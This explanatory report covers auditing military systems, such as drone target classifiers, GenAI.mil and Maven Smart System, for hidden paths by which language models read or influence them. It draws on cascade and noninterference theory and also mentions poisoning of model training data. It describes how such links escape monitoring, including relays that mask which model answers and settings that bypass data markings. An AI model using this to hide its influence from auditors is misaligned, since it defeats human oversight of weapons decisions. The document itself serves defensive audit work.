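# Auditing Military Systems for Software Links to General-Purpose AI Models

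## The systems under review and the six kinds of link

Armed forces run a great deal of software that does a single job. A typical example is a target classifier, which labels the vehicles in frames of drone video. Suppose reviewers test one thoroughly and find that it accepts only images, returns only labels from a fixed list, and has no code that could write a sentence or draw up a plan. It passes every test of narrowness they have. However, a mapping program reads the labels and sends them to a large language model (a system that answers text with text, like the one behind ChatGPT), asking where the drone should go next. The test report on the classifier is still accurate, but a language model now receives the classifier's output and, because its answer steers the drone, affects which frames the classifier will get.

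An audit for software links looks for paths like that one. Its hardest task is to justify the claim that no general-purpose model can influence a given system.

### Components, systems and connections

A narrow component is a piece of software built for one task. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wide range of military software and describes several such components. One is the algorithm in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, which learned from more than 800,000 image frames how to capture fixed targets without the operator in an emergency. Another is the face-recognition service that the company Clearview AI offered to Ukraine.

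A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks without anyone rebuilding it for each. The version of ChatGPT that the Pentagon put online in August 2026 supports work on planning, policy, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), and staff can use the same model for chores such as travel forms.

A system consists of several components, the connections between them and the people who operate them. Many military systems are mixed, so neither "narrow" nor "general" describes the whole system. Wood and colleagues give the example of MetaConstellation, a data platform from the software company Palantir, and rely largely on the company's own claims. Its vision models track vehicles and buildings, other models parse text, user-written rules trigger alerts, and an interface takes questions in plain English.

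The paper mainly argues that people should stop debating "AI" and name the type of system they mean, because the faults of a face-recognition service have little in common with those of a chatbot. A footnote adds that a system that is not a language model might still contain one for a separate function. The footnote matters more than the classification to an auditor, who cannot tell from a correct label what components a system contains. Wood and colleagues also leave out, for reasons of length, how forces deploy particular systems, though many links arise during deployment.

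A link is any path by which a general-purpose model can receive data from a component (exposure) or change the component's behaviour through the model's output (influence). These are the two directions a link can run in, and the drone example has both.

Programs connect in a few standard ways. An API (application programming interface) gives one program a defined way to request work or data from another, and the mapping program would probably use one to reach its language model. A plugin adds a function to an existing program, so an operator could install one to create the same connection without changing the mapping program's code. In a tool call, the language model sends the request, and another program runs a function such as a search or a change to a record. On a shared data bus, programs publish messages to a common channel under topics such as "vehicle detections", and any authorised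 program can subscribe to a topic and read its messages. The publishing program often has no list of subscribers.

An effector is equipment that acts on the physical world, such as a weapon or a jammer, and people worry most about paths from a model to an effector. The authorisation boundary encloses the hardware and software that one security approval covers. A model and the component it is linked to can easily fall under different approvals. Vincent reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have each cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest grade for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That grade covers the security of the place where the model runs and does not identify the programs elsewhere that send the model requests.

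### Six kinds of link

1. The component calls a model. A narrow program sends a request through an API and uses whatever comes back. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a Palantir command platform, appears to work this way: in September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that its users had moved from Anthropic's model to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok, as Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports. The platform stayed and the models behind it changed. Where a model is that easy to replace, its name may appear only in a settings file, and a reviewer who reads the code alone will not learn which model answers.

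2. A model calls the component as a tool. This is how AI agents work, which Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) defines as autonomous systems that use language models to perform tasks without a person intervening at each turn. One Pentagon project, Agent Network, aims to embed agents in command-and-control systems, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). CDAO, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, launched it with US Indo-Pacific Command and plans to deploy the first "targeting agents" within a year. The published descriptions do not list the programs these agents will call, though a targeting agent with no access to detections or maps would have little to work on. The awkward point for a reviewer is that a classifier used as a tool needs no alteration. It returns labels to an agent exactly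 as it would to any other caller, so the evidence is in the access lists and logs and not in the classifier.

3. The component and the model share a bus or a database. The War Data Platform, which pools the Pentagon's logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data, is the clearest example. Olness (2026), in *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, tells military engineers that they can connect language-model agents directly to the platform and query live data such as failure rates of parts. A maintenance program that stored its predictions there would be exposed to a model its developers had never heard of. Reading alone gives exposure. Influence needs a return path, and Olness sketches one as a long-term vision, in which AI monitors failure data and the system automatically starts a review of the relevant military standard. The briefing deserves some caution. It mixes working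 features with plans, and its last slide reproduces the prompt that Olness used to have an AI tool draft it. But GovCon Wire quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, describing an agent that combined four data sources into one dashboard, which makes the general picture credible. Olness also notes that an agent inherits the data permissions of whoever is using it. A reviewer therefore cannot draw up one list of what "the model" can read, because the list differs from user to user.

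4. A model sits inside the component. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool for searching policy documents, did one narrow job with a language model inside it. Wood and colleagues approve of the design, since the tool mostly retrieved documents and wrote little text of its own. Other cases are harder to read from outside. The company Primer sells a system that filters intercepted Russian radio traffic, translates it and summarises it in bullet points. Its marketing speaks of "analytical machine learning", which Wood and colleagues can only gloss as "likely natural language processing". Translation and summary are things that language models do well, and also things that older, narrower software can do. A brochure will not settle which one a buyer has received.

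5. A model wrote the component's code or labelled its training data. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports. Code written this way may run for years with no connection to any model, and a search of network traffic would find nothing. The same goes for stored records. U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* describes how the service used a language model to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, work that it put at 50,000 hours by hand. Any program that later reads those descriptions is working from a model's output. Whether this counts as influence depends on the wording of the claim. The model cannot change the component now, but it has already shaped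 it, and an honest audit has to say which of the two it is denying.

6. A person copies text between them. Someone pastes a component's output into a chat window, reads the answer, and types part of it into another program. No software connection exists at any point. On a network diagram the two programs look entirely separate.

### GenAI.mil and the human relay

The largest human relay on record is probably GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok joined at the end of August 2026. More than 2 million people used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). An unnamed official told Vincent in September that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Under that rule, a model has processed every memo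 and plan brought to the office, but the finished file may not show it.

The portal is for unclassified work only, so users may not paste secret material into it. This restriction reduces the exposure of secrets but does much less to limit the portal's influence on classified work, because an officer can read an answer on one screen and type it into a classified system on another.

Accounts differ on how much GenAI.mil depends on people to carry the text. A second official told Vincent in the same month that "there's no API access to GenAI.mil" and that they could not build agents or have the tool inside their inbox. If this account were complete, nearly all of the portal's links to other military software would depend on people to carry the text.

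GenAI.mil had no API at first. In January 2026, Rugge and Schaeffer complained in *A first look at GenAI.mil* that this kept anyone from integrating the portal with mission planning software or logistics trackers. The portal had an API by the time Silas Schaeffer reviewed it again, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, he reported that the API often failed to connect with developers' applications, that agents could not reach email or internal file stores, and that people who wanted a spreadsheet often had to copy out raw text and build it themselves.

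The remark about agents is even weaker. On 10 March, Google vice president Kelly (2026) announced a tool for building agents on GenAI.mil, and GovCon Wire reports that Pentagon employees had built 20,000 agents within about two weeks. The photograph above Vincent's own article shows sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents that July.

The official's claim therefore does not hold in general, though it may well be accurate about that official's own account. ChatGPT arrived on the portal with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to follow, so an API for Gemini did not necessarily mean an API for every model. The direction of a connection is also easy to confuse. An API to GenAI.mil would let a logistics tracker send requests to a model, whereas the connection Olness describes lets an agent on GenAI.mil send requests to a database, so a person could truthfully deny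 that the first exists while the second was running.

### Who asks for an audit

A commander who approves a strike has reason to know whether a language model ranked the targets or summarised the intercepts, because a text generator needs different checks from a vehicle detector. Security staff also have reason to know, because attackers can plant weaknesses in a model through its training data. Wood and colleagues point to research in which as few as 250 poisoned items were enough to compromise a model, and makers of language models gather much of their training data from the public internet. A targeting system that includes a language model also includes any weakness planted in it this way.

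Legislators also need this information, because a rule that treats narrow tools more leniently than general-purpose models works only if somebody can tell which kind a system contains. Allies who share sensor feeds will want to know whose model receives their data and under what terms. Some suppliers need the information too. Anthropic, for example, wanted its contract to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons, and a company cannot check a condition like that without knowing what its model is connected to.

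Other parties also rely on a promise that fielded military AI is narrow. That promise would matter most between rivals. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for an AI slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". His answer reflects a doubt that the other side would also hold back. If a government offered to restrict general-purpose models and keep only narrow military ones, its rivals would ask how anyone could verify that it had done so.

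### Why absence is harder to prove

A reviewer can show that a link exists with a single example, such as a logged request, a line of code or an operator who admits to pasting text between the system and a model, but showing that no link exists means ruling out every possible path. A system of 40 programs has 1,560 possible one-way connections between pairs (40 × 39), not counting databases, plugins or staff. Links can also be indirect. If a classifier feeds a map, the map feeds a report and a model reads the report, the classifier is linked to the model even though engineers connected it only to the map.

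Testing can miss links that are rarely used. Suppose a program calls a language model only in unusual conditions, on one mission in 100. A run of 300 test missions would miss the call about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), which most reviewers would accept. If the call happens on one mission in 10,000, the same 300 tests would miss it 97% of the time. These figures assume that the tests resemble real operations, which is doubtful for the conditions in which rare calls happen.

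Logs and tests record what a system did, not everything its construction allows. A claim that no model *can* influence the system therefore needs evidence that no route exists or that something blocks each one. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, blocks many routes, but not those from a model already on the inside. Testimony is weaker than both kinds of evidence. The official who said that GenAI.mil had no API was an insider with no evident reason to mislead, but was still wrong about the portal as a whole.

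A reviewer can hope to defend a smaller claim that names the system and its boundary, the direction of influence, the kinds of link examined and the date. The date matters because a component's connections can change without anyone modifying the component itself. On 26 June 2026, CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER's policy search into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). An accurate map of the tool's connections made the month before would have been out of date within weeks.

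## How narrow components combine into a general system

A system can be general even if every component is narrow, so a reviewer can't establish that the whole system is narrow by testing each component separately. Computer-security researchers encountered the same problem in the 1980s, when they were worried about leaked secrets, and much of what they worked out also applies to language models.

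### The cascade problem

In 1987 the US National Computer Security Center published the *Trusted Network Interpretation*, guidance on connecting computers that hold secrets at different classification levels. Officials accredited each computer for a range of levels, meaning they trusted it to keep those levels apart well enough for the risk involved.

The guidance includes an example with two computers. System A holds Secret and Top Secret files, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. System B holds Confidential and Secret files (Confidential is the lowest of the three levels), and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. Each computer has to separate two neighbouring levels, and officials have accepted the risk that somebody will break through. Engineers then connect the computers so that Secret files can pass between them. An attacker who breaks System A's protection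 can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret and send it across the link. If the attacker also breaks System B's protection, they can relabel the file as Confidential, and a user with the lowest clearance can read it. The connected pair therefore has to keep Top Secret files from users with only a Confidential clearance, which officials never judged either computer strong enough to do.

This is the cascade problem. The connection that causes it complies with the Center's interconnection rule, which allows a computer to send information only to a device approved for that level or a higher one. Each computer can check compliance using only its immediate neighbours, but somebody has to know the ranges of all the computers in the network to find a cascade. The owner of a target classifier has a similar problem, because checking only the classifier's immediate connections could miss a language model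 two or three connections further on.

The Center offered a quick test for ruling out a cascade, called the nesting condition. A network passes if, for every pair of computers, the two ranges have no level in common or one range lies inside the other. Systems A and B fail because they share the Secret level and neither range contains the other. The test doesn't depend on how the computers are connected, so A and B would fail even with no connection between them. Millen (1991), in *The Cascading Problem*, calls the test pessimistic for that reason. He also found that when the levels include need-to-know categories, some networks pass the test and still have a cascade.

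Millen describes a more exact method, which treats the network as a graph. Each point stands for one level on one computer, and each arrow for a way that information could move. An arrow has a resistance of zero if the move is permitted. If the move is a forbidden downgrade, the arrow's resistance equals the computer's resistance to attack. The resistance of a path is the highest resistance of any arrow on it, and a cascade exists if that figure is lower than the risk of the path's total drop in level. In one of his examples, the risk is 2 for a drop from Top Secret to Secret, 1 from Secret to Confidential and 3 from Top Secret to Confidential. On that scale, if System A and System B are each just strong enough for their own range, they have resistances of 2 and 1. The path through both has a resistance of 2, which is lower than the risk of 3, so a cascade exists.

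He warns that drawing connected systems as a single box can hide a cascade in a large network. Suppose a strong computer, accredited for all three levels, connects to System A. The pair has no cascade, so an auditor might draw it as one approved box. If System B then connects to the strong computer, an attacker can break System A, pass the file through the strong computer as ordinary Secret traffic, and break System B, without having to defeat the strong computer's protection. On the simplified diagram, the attacker would have to defeat the approved box, so the attack looks harder than it is.

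An AI audit can go wrong in the same way if auditors assume that a subsystem certified to contain no language model also blocks the output of one. The certificate may be accurate, yet the subsystem can still relay a model's output to other systems.

Finding cascades is much easier than repairing them within a budget. *The cascade vulnerability problem* (Horton, Harland and colleagues, 1993) gave a detection method whose running time grows roughly with the cube of the network's size, and *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gave a faster one. But Horton and colleagues proved that removing every cascade within a given budget is NP-complete, even under restrictive conditions, so no known method can do it in manageable (technically, polynomial) time on every network. *The Cascade Vulnerability problem*, by Gritzalis and Spinellis, uses simulated annealing, which tries random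 changes and gradually settles on a good repair, but doesn't guarantee the cheapest one.

### Components that are safe only when apart

A cascade requires an attacker to break something. In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough, a researcher at Odyssey Research Associates, pointed out that components can violate a security property when connected, even if they all work as designed. His papers on the subject include *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

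*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force, describes how the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference. A system meets their definition if deleting all its secret inputs would leave its public outputs unchanged. The definition can be adapted to an AI audit. A language model has no influence on a component if deleting every message the model ever sent would not change anything the component does.

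That version works only for systems whose outputs follow entirely from their inputs. For systems with some randomness, researchers used a looser property called deducibility security, under which an outsider cannot use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs. Brackin and colleagues explain that two programs can each have this property even though the system formed by connecting them does not.

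Two programs that each keep information secret can leak it when connected, even if neither malfunctions. In one example, each program receives secret messages and sends out a random number of its own secret messages. At noon it publishes whether the total number it has received and sent is "odd" or "even". Nobody can infer anything from this about the messages received, because the random number sent could make the total either odd or even. The programs are then connected so that each sends all its messages to the other, and only the first still receives messages from outside. Both count the messages that pass between them, but the first also counts those from outside. If one program publishes "odd" and the other "even", anyone can tell that an odd number of secret messages came in from outside.

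The leak depends on the loop between the programs. If the second program sent its messages somewhere else, their random number would hide the total again. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when engineers join components without feedback. But people normally use a language model in a feedback loop, where a program sends it a question, acts on the answer and sends another question.

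In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), McCullough described a stricter property, restrictiveness, that a network has if every system in it does. To rely on this, engineers would need to prove that each component is restrictive. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, so an auditor cannot infer a guarantee about the system from guarantees about its components and has to examine the connections.

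### A language model that runs the other components

In the security problems above, connected computers pass data along. A language model can also decide which components to run, in what order and on what data.

In an early demonstration, *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to the catalogue of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, many of which do a single job such as finding objects in a picture. ChatGPT first splits a user's request into tasks and identifies which tasks need the results of others. For each task, ordinary software finds models of the right type, ranks them by downloads and gives ChatGPT a shortlist with descriptions. ChatGPT picks a model for each task, the software runs the chosen models, and ChatGPT turns the results into an answer. When one user asked for a description of a picture and a count of the objects in it, the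 system ran three models, for classification, captioning and detection.

Human judges then assessed the system on 130 requests. It succeeded on 63% with GPT-3.5 as the planner, 16% with Vicuna-13b, a weaker language model, and 7% with Alpaca-13b. All three planners worked from the same kind of catalogue, which suggests that connecting narrow models is not enough to make a general system. Most of the generality comes from the planner, and the connections let the planner use abilities it lacks. In *HuggingGPT*, the planner can call a new specialist model once a description is added, with no change to the planner's instructions.

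GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later systems do this much better. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Orchestrator, to manage other models and tools. They tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Before training, the small model scored 3.2% alone and 4.7% with web search and a program for running code. When it could also call other AI models, it scored 30.6%, and training raised this to 37.1%. GPT-5, with search and code tools but no other models to call, scored 35.1% at about three times the cost. A reviewer who tested the small model alone would have had little idea of what it could do once connected. GPT-5 was among the models it could call, so much of this ability was borrowed, but that hardly matters for an audit because the connected system can still use it.

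The closest published parallel to a drone classifier is a civilian system described in *RemoteAgent* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It answers vague requests about images taken from above, such as "can you point out any planes here?" A general-purpose model that reads text and images answers simple questions itself. When a request needs exact outlines or many objects marked at once, the model calls a specialist tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tool calls. One of these tools assesses building damage. After training, the general-purpose model matched 95% of requests to the right kind of task, up from 49%. On a standard detection test, the combined system scored 77.8, compared with 78.7 for the best specialist and 56.7 for a general model that marked the objects without help.

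Yao and colleagues used the official versions of the specialist tools, so the plane detector stayed the same, but someone with no technical training could now use it by typing a sentence. The system ran on a small group of local machines and answered in just over a second, so the design does not require a distant data centre.

*RSure-Agent* (2026) lists about half a dozen other systems in which language models run tools for analysing such images, so this design is now common. The specialist models still limit the results. In tests for *Earth-Agent* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 77% for calling the right tools in any order but gave the right final answer only 59% of the time, partly because the specialist models made mistakes even when GPT-5 had chosen them correctly. *OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) is more troubling for auditors. Its developers ran one test with only six ready-made models from a benchmark,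 and the agent had to create the other tools it needed. A reviewer could not learn everything such a system can do from a list of the tools its developers supplied.

### Nine components on a map

In a hypothetical network, a camera (C) sends pictures to a target classifier (T), which publishes labels on a shared bus (B). A logistics planner (L) publishes supply data on the same bus. A battle manager (M), a staff display (D) and a report assistant (R) read the bus. The battle manager sends tasks to a weapon-assignment tool (W). The report assistant sends what it reads to a language model (G) and publishes the model's summary on the bus.

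The ten flows are C→T, T→B, L→B, B→M, B→D, B→R, M→W, R→G, G→R and R→B. Only the report assistant connects directly to the language model.

Following the arrows forward from G, the language model, shows which components it can influence. G reaches R, R reaches B, B reaches M and D, and M reaches W. Following further arrows adds no new components. The language model can therefore influence five of the other eight components, including W, the tool that assigns weapons, which is four steps away.

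Tracing the arrows backward from G shows which components are exposed. R sends to G, B sends to R, T and L send to B, and C sends to T. The classifier is on this list but not on the list of influenced components. Tracing backward from T confirms this, since only the camera can affect it. The classifier's labels reach the language model, so it would be false to say that the classifier has no link to one. If the map is complete, however, no language model can influence the classifier.

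Suppose the reviewers remove R→B, so that the assistant shows its summaries only on its own screen. G then reaches only R. It cannot influence the other seven components, but the same five are still exposed.

Some months later, the engineers retrain the classifier T to improve it. They use labels that staff corrected in the report assistant with help from the language model, which adds the flow R→T. G's influence now passes through R and T to the bus B, and from there to M, D and W as before. Although the reviewers' cut is still in place, G now influences six of the eight components, one more than before the cut.

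| Component | Exposed to G? | Influenced by G at first? | After removing R→B? | After adding R→T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (C) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Classifier (T) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bus (B) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Battle manager (M) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Display (D) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logistics planner (L) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Report assistant (R) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
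| Weapon-assignment tool (W) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Network monitoring would probably miss the new flow, since the labels may travel only once, in a file on a disk. The language model could affect the battle manager's actions within seconds through the bus, but the training labels only let it shift what the classifier tends to classify as a tank, and it cannot reverse that shift until somebody retrains the classifier.

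### The audit procedure

The same steps work for a real system. Most of the effort goes into the early ones.

1. Fix the claim. "G cannot influence W" is a claim that somebody can check, while "the system is narrow" is too vague. The wording has to cover training as well as live operation, or the retraining flow will fall outside it. The deletion test from noninterference is a good way to make the claim exact: if G had never sent anything, would W have done the same things?

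2. List the components. Databases belong on the list, as do people who carry data from one program to another and any tools that an agent can create for itself. If there are several general-purpose models, include all of them and trace from all of them together.

3. Draw the flows according to who communicates with whom, which may differ from the cabling. Millen gives an example in which two computers exchange encrypted messages through encryption devices. An analyst who drew only the physical cables would think that an attacker had to defeat one of those devices, and would miss a cascade between the computers at either end. His remedy is to draw a direct arrow between the two that really communicate. He also mentions staff who carry tapes between computers that have no connection. If they do this routinely, he suggests, there is a case for counting the risk in the same way as for a network.

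4. Mark the direction and kind of each flow. A flow may be a live message, a stored record, training data, program code or text that a person retypes. Direction can be misleading, because many supposedly one-way connections return an acknowledgement. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* counts a connection as one-way only if it has no acknowledgements.

5. Compute what is reachable, forward from the models for influence and backward from them for exposure. This is the easy part. The method that Millen uses to compare all pairs of points takes about n³ steps for n points, which is 64,000 for a system of 40 programs. A laptop does that almost instantly.

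6. Cut. The 1987 guidance suggests removing a connection, putting a stronger computer at a critical point, or encrypting traffic so that the computers in between cannot read it. Encryption does nothing about a path between two computers that need to talk to each other. Whatever the method, something has to enforce the cut. An instruction telling staff not to paste summaries into the battle manager leaves the arrow where it was.

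7. Recompute after every change, including changes to training data. In the nine-component network one file of labels undid the reviewers' work.

Some versions of step 6 avoid the difficulty that Horton and colleagues found. To keep all general-purpose models away from one weapon tool, a reviewer needs to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates two points on a graph. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, and standard methods find it quickly. The problem becomes hard again when the reviewer must keep different models away from different components while leaving other paths open.

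The calculation also does not measure what the system's users lose when a link is cut. Removing M→W would protect the weapon tool just as well as removing R→B, but the battle manager could no longer assign weapons.

### When the map flags nearly everything

A practical engineer will object that real systems have so many connections that a language model anywhere in them can reach almost everything, and that a test which always gives the same answer is useless. The invented network supports this objection. Its nine components have 72 possible one-way connections (9 × 8), and the original network used only ten. If the battle manager can also turn the camera, the network gains an eleventh connection, M→C. G then reaches the camera through the bus and the battle manager, and the classifier through the camera. With 11 of the 72 possible connections in use, G influences seven of the other eight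 components, all except the logistics planner.

Cascade analysis had the same problem, since sound networks can fail the nesting condition. Millen still used the analysis to find the few places that deserved closer work, on the principle that "an ounce of analysis can prevent a pound of risk assessment". He also made the map more detailed by giving each level on each computer its own point.

A bus can be split in much the same way. Suppose the network lets the report assistant publish only under a topic called "notes", and the battle manager reads only "detections" and "supplies". If the reviewer draws each topic as its own point in the original network, G reaches the assistant, the notes and the display, but no longer reaches the battle manager or the weapon tool. Much of the apparent risk came from drawing the bus as one component. This result holds only if the bus software enforces the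 topic permissions, so the reviewer has to test them.

Flows also differ in how much they can carry. If the assistant may publish only a status code with 16 possible values, each message carries at most 4 bits. A free-text note of 1,000 characters, written with 32 symbols, can carry 5,000 bits. A path can carry no more per message than its lowest-capacity flow, so a reviewer can label each arrow with its capacity and look for the path from G to each component that can carry the most. Millen's calculation can find this path if it is changed to maximize the smallest capacity along a path instead of minimizing the largest cost.

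A narrow flow is also much easier to test. A reviewer can send the battle manager all 16 codes and record what it does with each, which would be impossible for every possible 1,000-character note. The advantage shrinks if the battle manager remembers earlier messages, because ten codes in a row make about 1.1 trillion sequences (16 to the power of 10). Even then, the codes are far easier to test than free text, and reviewers can state more exactly that G can influence M, but only by choosing among 16 codes whose effects they have recorded.

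Capacity alone is a poor guide to danger, because a message that approves a strike needs only one bit. Reviewers therefore also have to check a flow's authority, meaning what the receiving component will do based on the message alone. This can range from nothing, for a long note on a display, to assigning a missile, for a single code sent to the weapon tool.

On the network with separate topics, the language model's notes still reach the display. If an officer reads a note there and gives the battle manager an order, this adds the flow D→M and puts the battle manager and the weapon tool back on the list. The influence now passes through a person who can refuse, which offers some protection, but an audit then has to check how often officers reject bad notes, how much time they have, and what else they can see.

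Millen describes T. M. P. Lee's argument that two moderately strong computers, one after the other, may resist an attacker about as well as one stronger computer, provided that their flaws are independent. Lee added that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. The same condition applies to the officer, who is a separate check on the language model when comparing a note with the original drone video. If the officer instead asks the same model whether the note is right, the second answer may contain the same mistake.

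## Maven Smart System: target detectors connected to language models

The US military's Maven Smart System has most of the same parts as the invented nine-component network. It connects target detectors, a shared store of data, a tool that ranks possible weapons, language models and a person who approves strikes. Enough information is public to map most of the connections between these parts. But the settings the military uses are mostly secret, and a single setting can determine whether a language model is allowed to change a record or only read it.

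### Why the platform exists

Project Maven began in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in Pirate Wires' *How the military is using Palantir* that Maven's detectors could find cars and people, but military staff, who worked with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper and email, had no good way to use the results.

Palantir became the main industry partner after Google withdrew in 2018, and its platform connects the detectors to the rest of the targeting process. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports Stanley's March 2026 remark that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The Pentagon bought the platform for its links, so an auditor should expect to find many.

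CSIS uses "Maven" for the whole programme, including the detectors, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays and uses their output. News reports often don't distinguish the two, so "Maven" in a sentence such as "Maven suggested the target" could mean a vision model, a ranking tool or a language model.

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. A senior official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. In October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

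Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This makes links harder to see from outside. A reviewer can monitor the network traffic between two separate products, but when one platform does both jobs, the same exchange may be just a read from a shared database.

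### One detection, from camera to strike

Palantir's public manuals describe its commercial platform, which may differ in features and settings from the classified Maven Smart System that CSIS describes. The manuals are probably still a fair guide. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that call Maven Logic a "no-code development tool" for building, testing and releasing functions powered by language models, and Palantir's *AIP Logic* describes a commercial product in almost the same words. Both Maven Smart System and the commercial platform use language models through AIP, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform.

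When a drone films a missile launcher, a computer-vision model finds and labels the launcher in the video, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Detectors like this can be unreliable. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer detectors may do better. CSIS does not describe a language model at this step.

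The label then enters a shared data model. Palantir's version, the Ontology, represents things such as vehicles, aircraft and reports as objects with properties (such as position or fuel level) and links to one another. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes the Ontology and the underlying datasets as the two layers from which applications take their data.

A language model can read and write data in a data pipeline before anyone asks it a question. Palantir's *Use LLM node in Pipeline Builder* explains how to run a model over an entire dataset as one stage of the pipeline. A builder could use this to turn free-text field reports into a "vehicle type" column, which later users might mistake for an ordinary data field.

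Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, and Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to the organisation's own information and tools. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. CSIS also describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which detections from an outside AI system flowed into the platform and an assistant answered questions about them. In another of the post's examples, an assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next.

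When the user selects the launcher as a target, the platform proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS calls the ranking tool a recommendation algorithm and doesn't describe it as a language model, so it may well be a narrow component. But it depends on recorded data, so if a language model had altered a recorded position or fuel level, the ranking could change without any change to the algorithm.

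A person then approves the strike and orders it through the same interface. Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Cameras and other sensors record the effects, and the recordings go back into the platform as new data. The path is therefore a loop, so guarantees about its separate components may no longer hold for the whole.

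| Step | What a language model could read | What a language model could write | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the launcher | Nothing described | Nothing described | CSIS |
| Label enters the shared data | Datasets that a builder selects | New columns of data | Palantir's commercial manuals |
| User or assistant asks about it | Detections and uploaded documents | Answers and recommendations | CSIS |
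| Same step, with editing allowed | The same | Changes to records | Palantir's commercial manuals |
| Platform ranks strike assets | The ranking, if a builder offers it as a tool | Records that the ranking uses | Inference from the manuals |
| Person approves | The target's record | Summaries that the person reads | Inference from CSIS |
| Sensors record the effects | New detections | Answers about the damage | Inference from CSIS |

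The detectors are exposed to a language model because their labels reach the assistants. A language model could also influence them through retraining, as in the nine-component network. Staff check the detectors' labels in the platform, but CSIS does not describe what happens to the corrections, so a reviewer would need to ask.

### How a language model gets in

On the commercial platform, administrators have to enable each language model individually, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. Palantir recommends the models it supplies, but customers can register their own. Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP* describes the current procedure, which dates from March 2026. A registered model can run on the customer's hardware or at a web address outside the platform.

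Palantir's *Models backed by REST API sources* explains how to add a model that is reached through a web address. The administrator creates a connection with the provider's address, port and login method, then turns on one setting that lets the platform export data over the connection and another that lets it do so "without markings validations". A marking is a label that restricts data to people with the matching permission. The administrator then names the model, declares what it can do (including whether it can make tool calls), limits how many requests it may receive, and makes it available to everyone or to chosen groups. The model then appears in the same menus as Palantir's own models.

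Even with the check on markings turned off, a separate policy controls which marked data a model may receive. If the administrator leaves the policy for the new model blank, the customer's general policy applies. A policy written for that model replaces the general one completely, even if it allows all data. A reviewer who read only the general policy could conclude that no model may receive a certain class of data when one model may receive all of it.

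The list of people with access to the connection also does not reliably show who uses the model. Once an administrator has registered the model, a different settings page controls access to it, so users need no permission on the connection.

The name shown for a model may not identify the model in use. Palantir's *Models backed by compute modules* covers models that run on the customer's own machines, including machines on air-gapped networks. The same method lets a customer build a relay that passes requests to several outside providers but appears to users as one model. The relay can also add instructions to each request or remove sensitive data from it. A reviewer would see one menu entry and would have to read the relay's code to learn which models it uses.

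Installations that predate March 2026 may contain models registered in an older way. In the example in Palantir's *Register an LLM using function interfaces [Legacy]*, a programmer writes a function that calls OpenAI's web address and includes the model's name in the code. If such a function still runs, an auditor who checks only the new registration page could miss it.

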